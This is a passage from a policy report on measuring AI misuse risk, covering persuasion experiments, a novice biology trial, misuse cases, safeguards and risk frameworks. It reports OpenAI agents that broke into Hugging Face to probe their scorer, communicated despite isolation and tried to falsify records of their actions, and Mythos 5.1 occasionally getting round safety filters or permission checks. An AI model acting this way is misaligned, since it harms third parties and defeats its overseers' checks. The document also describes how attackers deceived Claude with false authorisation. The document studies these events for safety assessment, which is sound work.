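Increasing the number of claims often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not, but asking the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence reduced its share from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate.

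The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making many claims quickly. The harm to the person persuaded is similar whether the falsehoods caused the persuasion or only accompanied it.

Such persuasion may gradually become manipulation. Claims that come too quickly for a listener to check may wear down her reasoning, even if nobody intended that.

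### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2025 experiments, which compared models with one another, by comparing models with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were typing to a human or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

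The human opponents had strong incentives. The tournament winners in the table below were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The median canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations in their career.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
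|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

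Limiting the AI's speed and reply length had a much clearer effect. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI also had the advantage when real money was involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21p compared with a conversation about something else, and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

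Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made four and a half months after the first. Because the effects fade, one conversation may matter little to an election a year away, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay persuaded until the money is transferred.

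The setting suited the AI. The canvassers' usual work depends on meeting people in person, and the debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their claim to text. A friend, a doctor or a good salesman on the phone might do better.

### Knowledge of people, or direction

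A developer who wants to limit persuasion needs to know whether these gains come from a better model of people or from directing the same knowledge differently. Persuasion is partly a problem of knowledge in the first case, while the instructions and later training matter more in the second.

Prompting is the clearest example of how directing a model differently can change its influence without changing its knowledge. The same models moved opinion 27% further when the researchers asked for facts and evidence.

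The software chose between replies using a system that predicted changes of mind, which was a small world model of listeners. It used these predictions much as the bank's system uses its forecasts to pick the best of fifty texts. The small Llama model could already write the winning replies but couldn't identify them.

The predictor had learned to favour replies with more claims, but in the open models the method added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about a seventh of its 2.32-point gain. The predictor probably also learned other things that people respond to, so better knowledge of people did help.

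Knowing more about the individual listener hardly helped. That may be because participants' opinions and demographic details reveal little about what would change their minds. A fraudster may have different information, such as that a customer has just lost her job or which shop she paid this morning. The question is still open, because Akbulut and colleagues also point to other research in which messages matched to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

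A better understanding of people seems to explain even less of the AI's lead over human experts. When the AI was slowed down, it had the same knowledge but only tied with the debaters. Speed had let it present more of what it knew about the issue.

On this evidence, most of the measured gains came from changing how the models used and presented knowledge they already had. This favours the view that knowledge is neutral, at least for political persuasion. Removing facts about human psychology would probably limit such persuasion less than controlling how developers train models to win arguments. However, larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and no one has separated the effect of their knowledge about people from that of their other knowledge.

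### Novices in a laboratory

Studies of practical help also need human participants, because how much a model helps depends on the person using it. The largest laboratory test so far is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

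The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

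The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing an engineered virus of a type used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about which group was better. The trial's planners had expected 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

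The results for single tasks are more informative. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in the later tasks, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that the language models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone with a 30% chance alone would have about a 43% chance with a language model, with an interval from 22% to 79%. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a tripling unlikely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or even a small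 loss.

### How a model can know a lot and help little

The models in the trial had seemed very capable in tests. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use from the first day, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

An expert writes such a question with the relevant details and the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory may not know which details matter, and may not notice when something has gone wrong or an answer is mistaken. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of cloudy cells might have let a model diagnose the problem.

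People who used the models more didn't tend to be more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people who had access to the models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without access became more confident.

On computer-based tasks, users can fail to draw on much of a model's ability. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet models alone often outperformed the novices using them. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one demanding virology test, experts scored 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%.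 The latest models may have been newer than those the novices used, which would account for some of the gap.

Help on these tasks was much greater than in the laboratory, where people with a correct answer still have to carry out the work. The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and can't easily put into words. The trial only partly supports this explanation. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet.

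The models also often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and materials for the assembly task, so although participants with models ordered materials sooner, they were no more likely to order the right ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a new analysis of the participants' conversations. It concludes that frequent wrong answers were a barrier in addition to missing skill, and reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

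If so, the trial's result is a poor guide to current models. People gain tacit knowledge slowly, through practice, but a developer can replace a model that gives wrong answers with one that gives right ones. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. However, a study of old conversations can't show that better advice would produce better results in the lab.

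Newer trials have not settled the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers material help to novices, but the trial cannot support that conclusion because it had few participants, one extreme result and no laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, but the published laboratory evidence still comes mainly from the models of mid-2025.

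### Paid volunteers and harmless stakes

Research ethics limit all these experiments in similar ways. Participants risked a few pounds at most, and people may guard their savings more carefully than a bonus. People may also be easier to manipulate when they are truly frightened, but no ethics committee would let researchers frighten participants that much.

Paying participants keeps them in the conversation. In the 2026 political experiments, a typical exchange lasted 14 minutes, but a stranger who starts arguing about housing policy by text message may get no reply. Akbulut and colleagues also prevented participants from leaving the browser window, so that they couldn't discover that the organisations were invented. A bank's customer, by contrast, can ring the number on her card. These differences probably made the messages work better in the experiments than they would in ordinary life.

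These experiments could understate the danger from a fraudster who sends messages in bulk. Each experiment measures an average over a few hundred or a few thousand people. If a scam fools one person in a thousand, a group of 1,000 would contain about one victim, too few to distinguish from chance. A fraudster who sent the same text to a million people would have about a thousand victims.

None of the experiments included a malicious user. In the persuasion studies, researchers wrote the instructions and kept them fixed, whereas a fraudster would revise them after every failure. The DeepMind experiments tested the model only as the manipulator in a conversation, not as a tool for preparing fake reviews or a false identity.

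The volunteers in the laboratory trial had no harmful purpose and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could do both and keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks. But the researchers gave the volunteers a working laboratory and every material they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The researchers also divided the work into separate tasks that the volunteers never had to combine into a complete project.

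An attacker might not be a novice either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the trial, prior experience had no detectable effect on how much the models helped, but nearly all participants had so little experience that an effect would have been hard to detect.

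## Evidence from real use and from restricted releases

None of the experiments with people could include a real fraudster. Companies that run AI models online sometimes catch one, and they can see from his requests what he wanted from the model. In the bank case, investigators might find that he used the model to sort stolen phone numbers by bank and never asked for help with his text messages, because the old ones worked.

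*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) places such evidence in the last of three stages for judging whether people will misuse a system. Testers first establish *plausibility*, meaning that the system can do the harmful thing at least once. They then measure *performance*, or how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with other tools. Finally, investigators look for *observed use* to find out whether anyone really uses the system this way. Tests of models and experiments with volunteers belong to the first two stages.

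Observers record who uses the system, for what purpose and how often. What they find can overturn earlier assumptions. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

However, a company sees only the misuse it catches. Suppose 1,000 careless fraudsters and 100 careful ones use a model, and the company catches half of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. Its records will contain 500 careless fraudsters and two careful ones, so careful fraudsters will make up one in 251 of the fraudsters on record when they are really one in 11 of those using the model. Goldstein and Sastry also pointed out that no third party was verifying whether companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.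 For models that people download and run themselves, investigators depend on sources such as criminal forums and leaked chats.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the main claims in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, and said the group had tried to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude, Anthropic's model, reportedly carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

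The operators told Claude that they worked for a cyber security firm testing defences. Honest testers make similar requests, so no one could detect the lie from the wording alone. An honest tester has the owner's permission, but a model can't confirm that from a conversation. Any conclusion about intent had to come from the group's actions, such as which organisations it chose and what it did once inside.

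*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used a public catalogue of attackers' methods to compare GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 of these methods, against a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for a person. The operators supplied the goal and the means of acting, and relied on a generally available model for the rest.

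That same month, Ars Technica reported that outside researchers questioned whether the attack was so autonomous. The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. If people chose the targets and decided what to steal, their small share of the work included the decisions that made the operation espionage.

### Misuse that Anthropic has caught

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The table lists some of the uses they found, and an account can appear in several rows.

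| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing or refining malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for people who used Claude briefly or cautiously.

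The risk rating shows how an investigator can handle unclear intent. It adds scores for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Suppose a beginner who means no harm accidentally gets Claude to build a program that can spread from computer to computer, and the three scores are 0, 9 and 8. Multiplying them would give 0, but adding them gives 17, so the case still gets attention. Guru and colleagues warn that the rating measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

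The users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the rating. This fits the idea that models help people attempt attacks that were once beyond them, although the rating reflects Anthropic's judgment of each case and does not measure uplift.

A later account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It describes five cases of biological misuse and six involving conventional weapons, of which three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so these numbers don't measure how common each kind of misuse is.

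One of the fraud cases resembles the bank example on a large scale. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers they were talking to real people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters powered by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to do what the model could not, mainly to take live video calls and pass other checks that might have exposed the deception.

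The National (2026) quotes a complaint on X that Anthropic's latest claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because outsiders can't check how many cases Anthropic missed, or whether it chose cases that make its safeguards look good. But Anthropic did publish technical details that other companies can look for, and in one espionage case it pointed to a Microsoft report on the same method of attack.

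### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

Anthropic does not claim that anybody in the five biology cases intended harm. The users were working scientists. One wanted help with a funding application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work could help vaccine developers, but it could also make the virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The researcher might have been hiding a weapon or protecting unpublished work.

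Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a skilled one will make requests look beneficial. It adds that scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Even a perfect method of detecting a user's intent would not flag such a researcher, because the harmful intent lies with the people running the programme.

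Anthropic's filters blocked the request about the mosquito-borne virus. They let the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons and the researcher was studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot both permit beneficial work and prevent harm in areas where it can't reliably identify the user's intent. It now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked.

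### One model, two releases

Anthropic put this approach into practice with its release of 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and therefore the same knowledge. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in subjects such as biology and cyber security. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Comparing the two is close to a natural experiment, because the models have the same knowledge but different safeguards and access rules.

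Fable's cyber security safeguards work in two steps. First, a probe of the kind used to find knowledge inside models reads the model's activations and flags traffic that appears to concern cyber security. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's services, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

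The safeguards greatly affect what a user can do. With them off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack on an outdated version of the Firefox browser's code in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable, because the filters intervened consistently in all its tests of cyber capability and Opus 4.8 would have supplied the answers. It concludes that Fable gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. The same weights can thus give different people very different abilities, as one would expect if knowledge is neutral until used.

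That conclusion depends on the filters working. Anthropic describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. Training one model with hazardous knowledge and another without it would avoid the second problem but would cost much more.

The pair is less informative about misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that its predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026 with the same underlying model. Anthropic found no misuse of models in either class up to August, apart from one case of distillation. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for less than three months by then, and Mythos's vetted users differ from Fable's in many ways besides the safeguards on the models they use. Anyone with a harmful aim could also choose an older model. One researcher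 working on dangerous bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker filters. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help and that a more capable model would have helped much more. The stronger filters on newer models had probably reduced the harm, but they had also moved the activity to older models.

Safeguards also block some legitimate defensive work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer purely defensive requests than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 does. To block fewer of these requests, Anthropic lets Fable users look for weaknesses in a program's source code, but not in the finished program that customers receive. Defenders are more likely than attackers to have the source code, so having it is a rough sign of good intent. This sign is weakest for open-source software, because anyone can read the code.

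### Identity and stated purpose

Vetting replaces such guesses with questions about who the user is and why they want access. Anthropic has one programme for life scientists and plans to add Mythos 5.1 to another for cyber security. Only certain organisations in the US had access to Mythos at its release, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). OpenAI likewise restricts the advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to selected users. Anthropic also offers all its large business customers a product that uses Mythos to scan software for weaknesses and suggest repairs. It is available more widely because it gives customers one function of the model instead of the model itself.

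A user's stated purpose is easy to fake, as GTG-1002 showed. Models are poor at catching such lies by themselves, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Models do better when the purpose is obvious. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user broke the work into ordinary-looking tasks. Much of the protection against misuse therefore has to come from vetting users before a conversation starts.

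Identity is harder to fake, but attackers can use someone else's. One group of criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A check on the account would still have shown the company as the customer. A true identity can also mislead. An attacker in the same criminal network claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting flaws in their software, while also breaking in and extorting them. Reporting flaws is a respectable way for security researchers to earn money, so a record of such payments would strengthen an application for vetted access.

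People can also try again after being blocked. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform used for the mosquito-borne virus research, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. If a check stops nine out of ten malicious applicants, someone who applies ten times under different names has about a 65% chance of getting in, assuming the attempts are independent.

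These failures involved ordinary accounts, resellers and stolen keys. A programme that checks an applicant's employer and keeps records of what they do should be harder to deceive. The cases show how identity checks can fail, but not how often vetted users turn out to be malicious. Vetting can also deter misuse even when reviewers misjudge a person's intent, because someone who has given their real name and employer has more to lose from being caught.

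### Harm without a malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Vetting users would not have prevented this, because the only users were OpenAI staff, who would have passed any check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

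OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, and the researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

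The agents already knew how to produce the answers themselves. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents' world model was accurate enough for them to break into another company, Hugging Face, but it was wrong about how their test was scored. With a more accurate model, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, although they would still have cheated.

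In the GTG-1002 case the user chose a harmful end, whereas here the agents chose harmful means to a harmless end, a passing score. They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, much as the models in PropensityBench used tools they knew were forbidden. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scorer. Anthropic has seen a milder version of this behaviour. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 got round safety filters or permission checks, or started other agents without such checks, apparently to finish a user's task.

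METR's reading of the motive depends mostly on what the agents wrote while reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues have warned that such text may not reflect what produced a model's behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack, to read much of the material. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it read about, which may have made their reasoning look better than it was. The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun it under different conditions to test their explanation.

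The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where it noted otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and suggested that companies should be legally required to admit investigators after serious incidents.

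## How risk assessments combine capability, intent and safeguards

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine test scores, the performance of its filters and records of past misuse. Security analysts have long faced a similar problem with weapons. In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that a state's perception of a threat equals its estimate of a rival's capability multiplied by its estimate of the rival's intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the rule to Singer and reports that defence analysts still use it.

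Capability and intent are multiplied because a threat requires both. France has nuclear weapons but no intent to use them on Belgium, while a terrorist group may intend to use nuclear weapons but have none. Multiplying gives a threat of zero in both cases, whereas adding would give a moderate threat in each.

Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted states to transfer their weapons to United Nations custody, which would have reduced capability. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead when the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared. But Russia kept the weapons, so the threat could return as soon as the intent did.

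### A worked example

Singer's formula has no term for safeguards. A version for AI misuse can include them:

added successes = *N* × *h* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *N* is the number of serious attempts at some crime each year, which reflects people's intent, and *h* is the share of those attempts in which the attacker gets the model's help, which depends on the safeguards. The chance of success is *p*₀ without help and *p*₁ with it, and the uplift is the difference between them.

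Suppose criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to shut down a hospital's computers. They get help from a model in 10% of attempts, and they succeed 3% of the time with help and 1% without. The table uses these invented numbers to show what the model adds, and how the result changes when one factor changes.

| Situation | Calculation | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 200 × 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.4 |
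| Safeguards gone, so every attacker gets help | 200 × 1.00 × 0.02 | 4.0 |
| Twice as many attempts | 400 × 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.8 |
| No uplift | 200 × 0.10 × 0 | 0 |

The criminals would succeed twice a year without the model and 2.4 times a year with it. Losing the safeguards would increase the successes added by the model tenfold, from 0.4 to 4 a year. If the model provided no uplift, the safeguards would make no difference, because the help they block would be useless.

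The calculation counts successes but leaves out how bad each one is. A society might accept an extra 0.4 shutdowns a year, or two every five years, in return for a very useful model, but it would not accept the same number of engineered epidemics.

### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying the factors is reliable only if changing one does not change the others. Saperstein (1994) observed in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability* that models of friendliness and hostility between states generally left out the states' military capability, although common sense suggests that each strongly affects the other.

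A capable AI model can also lead people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have tried. Suppose news of the model doubles the number of attacks on hospitals from 200 to 400 a year, and successful attacks rise from 2 to 4.8. The model has then added 2.8 successes a year. In the table, it accounts for only 0.8 of these, because the calculation counts all 400 attacks as ones that would have happened anyway. The other 2 are the successes that the 200 new attacks would produce even if the model gave the attackers no help.

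Averages may also not show which attackers get the help. Suppose 20 of the original 200 attackers are skilled, and help raises their chance of success from 10% to 30%. The other 180 always fail, with or without help. The average chances are still 1% and 3%. If the skilled attackers are the ones who persist until they get past the safeguards, they receive all the help, and the model adds 4 successes a year instead of 0.4. The safeguards prevent none of these added successes, even though they block 90% of attempts. If instead only beginners benefit from help and they all give up at the first refusal, the model adds no successes. An evaluator therefore needs separate figures for each kind of attacker.

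Singer's rule also fails if an analyst applies it only to users and none of them intends harm. No user had malicious intent when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so multiplying capability by intent would have given a threat of zero. Analysts need to estimate the risk from the agents' propensities separately, for example by multiplying the number of tasks by the share in which an agent takes a harmful route and by the chance that it succeeds.

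### Marginal risk

The formula subtracts *p*₀ because it measures *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A test score for the model alone can't measure this. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says evaluators have to specify the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has. They then have to find out which obstacle the model weakens, how much faster or more reliable the attack becomes, and which human and physical obstacles remain. CSIS also recommends checking whether the same capability helps defenders.

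The marginal risk an evaluator finds depends heavily on whether they assess written plans or completed laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to models had no significant effect on whether people completed the whole series of tasks.

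The actor matters just as much. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The researchers were experts with specially trained models, DNA synthesis and a laboratory, so their success is evidence of what AI can add to a well-equipped team, but not to a beginner.

Evaluators also have to choose which existing tools to compare the model with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its biology threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers the marginal risk of releasing its own model likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers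 can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, applies a similar idea to model theft. It exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose attackers succeeded 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, and five developers in turn release models that each raise this by 0.4 percentage points. Each release adds little compared with the model before it, but after the last one, attackers are three times as likely to succeed as in 2021. Comparing each model with the previous one is the right way to predict what withholding one more model would achieve, which isn't much. But if every developer relies on that comparison, the danger can triple without any single release looking risky. Google acknowledges a related problem, that its safeguards protect society only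 if other developers provide similar protection.

### Where the rules put each factor

Samwald and colleagues divide the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities, and a broad group of affordances and other circumstances. The ability to manipulate or persuade is a capability, and a tendency to use that ability harmfully is a propensity. User intent belongs to the third group, which includes the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model, the model's tools, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this list as broader than what companies previously considered.

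The code gives capabilities more weight than the other sources. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers normally sort models into tiers. They must define these tiers by capability and may also include propensities or estimates of the risk itself. This emphasis comes from the AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs explained that the Act's definition of systemic risk centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

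Developers account for safeguards later. They have to test them under attack and leave a safety margin in case the safeguards fail or the evaluators missed some of the model's abilities. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, developers must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. In the hospital example, these risks are 0.4 and 4.0.

OpenAI also starts with capability. A model reaches its High threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment, without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. OpenAI notes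 that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's biology filters have much the same target as OpenAI's High threshold.

Google sets "critical capability levels" by identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. It treats a model below all of these levels as an acceptable risk. For a model above one of the misuse levels, Google estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, taking into account how widely it will release the model, what other models offer and how often related harm has happened.

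Propensities have a smaller role in both companies' frameworks. OpenAI considers whether a model tends to deliberately underperform in tests or undermine its own safeguards. If it finds that a model with High or Critical capabilities tends to undermine safeguards, it must show that the safeguards would work anyway. Google considers propensities when it assesses models that could accelerate AI research or escape human control. At the lower, "tracked" level for these risks, Google can accept a model that has the relevant capabilities but is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause harm.

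### Thresholds for manipulation

The companies disagree most about manipulation. Google added a critical level for it in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because this definition includes capability, misuse and additional harm, a test of persuasive skill alone can't show that a model has reached the level.

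A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new evaluations for this capability, including some with human participants. Its experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, for example, measured changes in participants' opinions and how they used small sums of money. To judge from those results whether the model could cause severe harm, assessors must also estimate who would misuse it, how many people they could reach and what they would ask those people to do.

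The EU code also requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, with a focus on large populations and decision-makers in high-stakes positions. The details are still being worked out. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories met the European Commission to discuss, among other things, how to identify scenarios where such manipulation might occur.

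OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not think the risks met its criteria for severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He pointed to the Critical threshold in the framework's earlier version, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. Such a model could cause severe harm, for example by persuading the staff of a power station to shut it down.

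OpenAI's position is easier to defend for the levels of persuasion researchers have measured so far. Even if a fraudster took £900 from each of a million bank customers, the £900 million loss would be far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Preventing such fraud therefore depends on the ordinary safeguards that developers maintain outside these frameworks.

### From findings to a release

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model behind both was very good at cyber attacks with its safeguards off. It also reports that Fable's filters limited attackers to the help they could already get from an older Claude model. Anthropic therefore released Fable to everyone, but gave direct access to Mythos only to vetted users.

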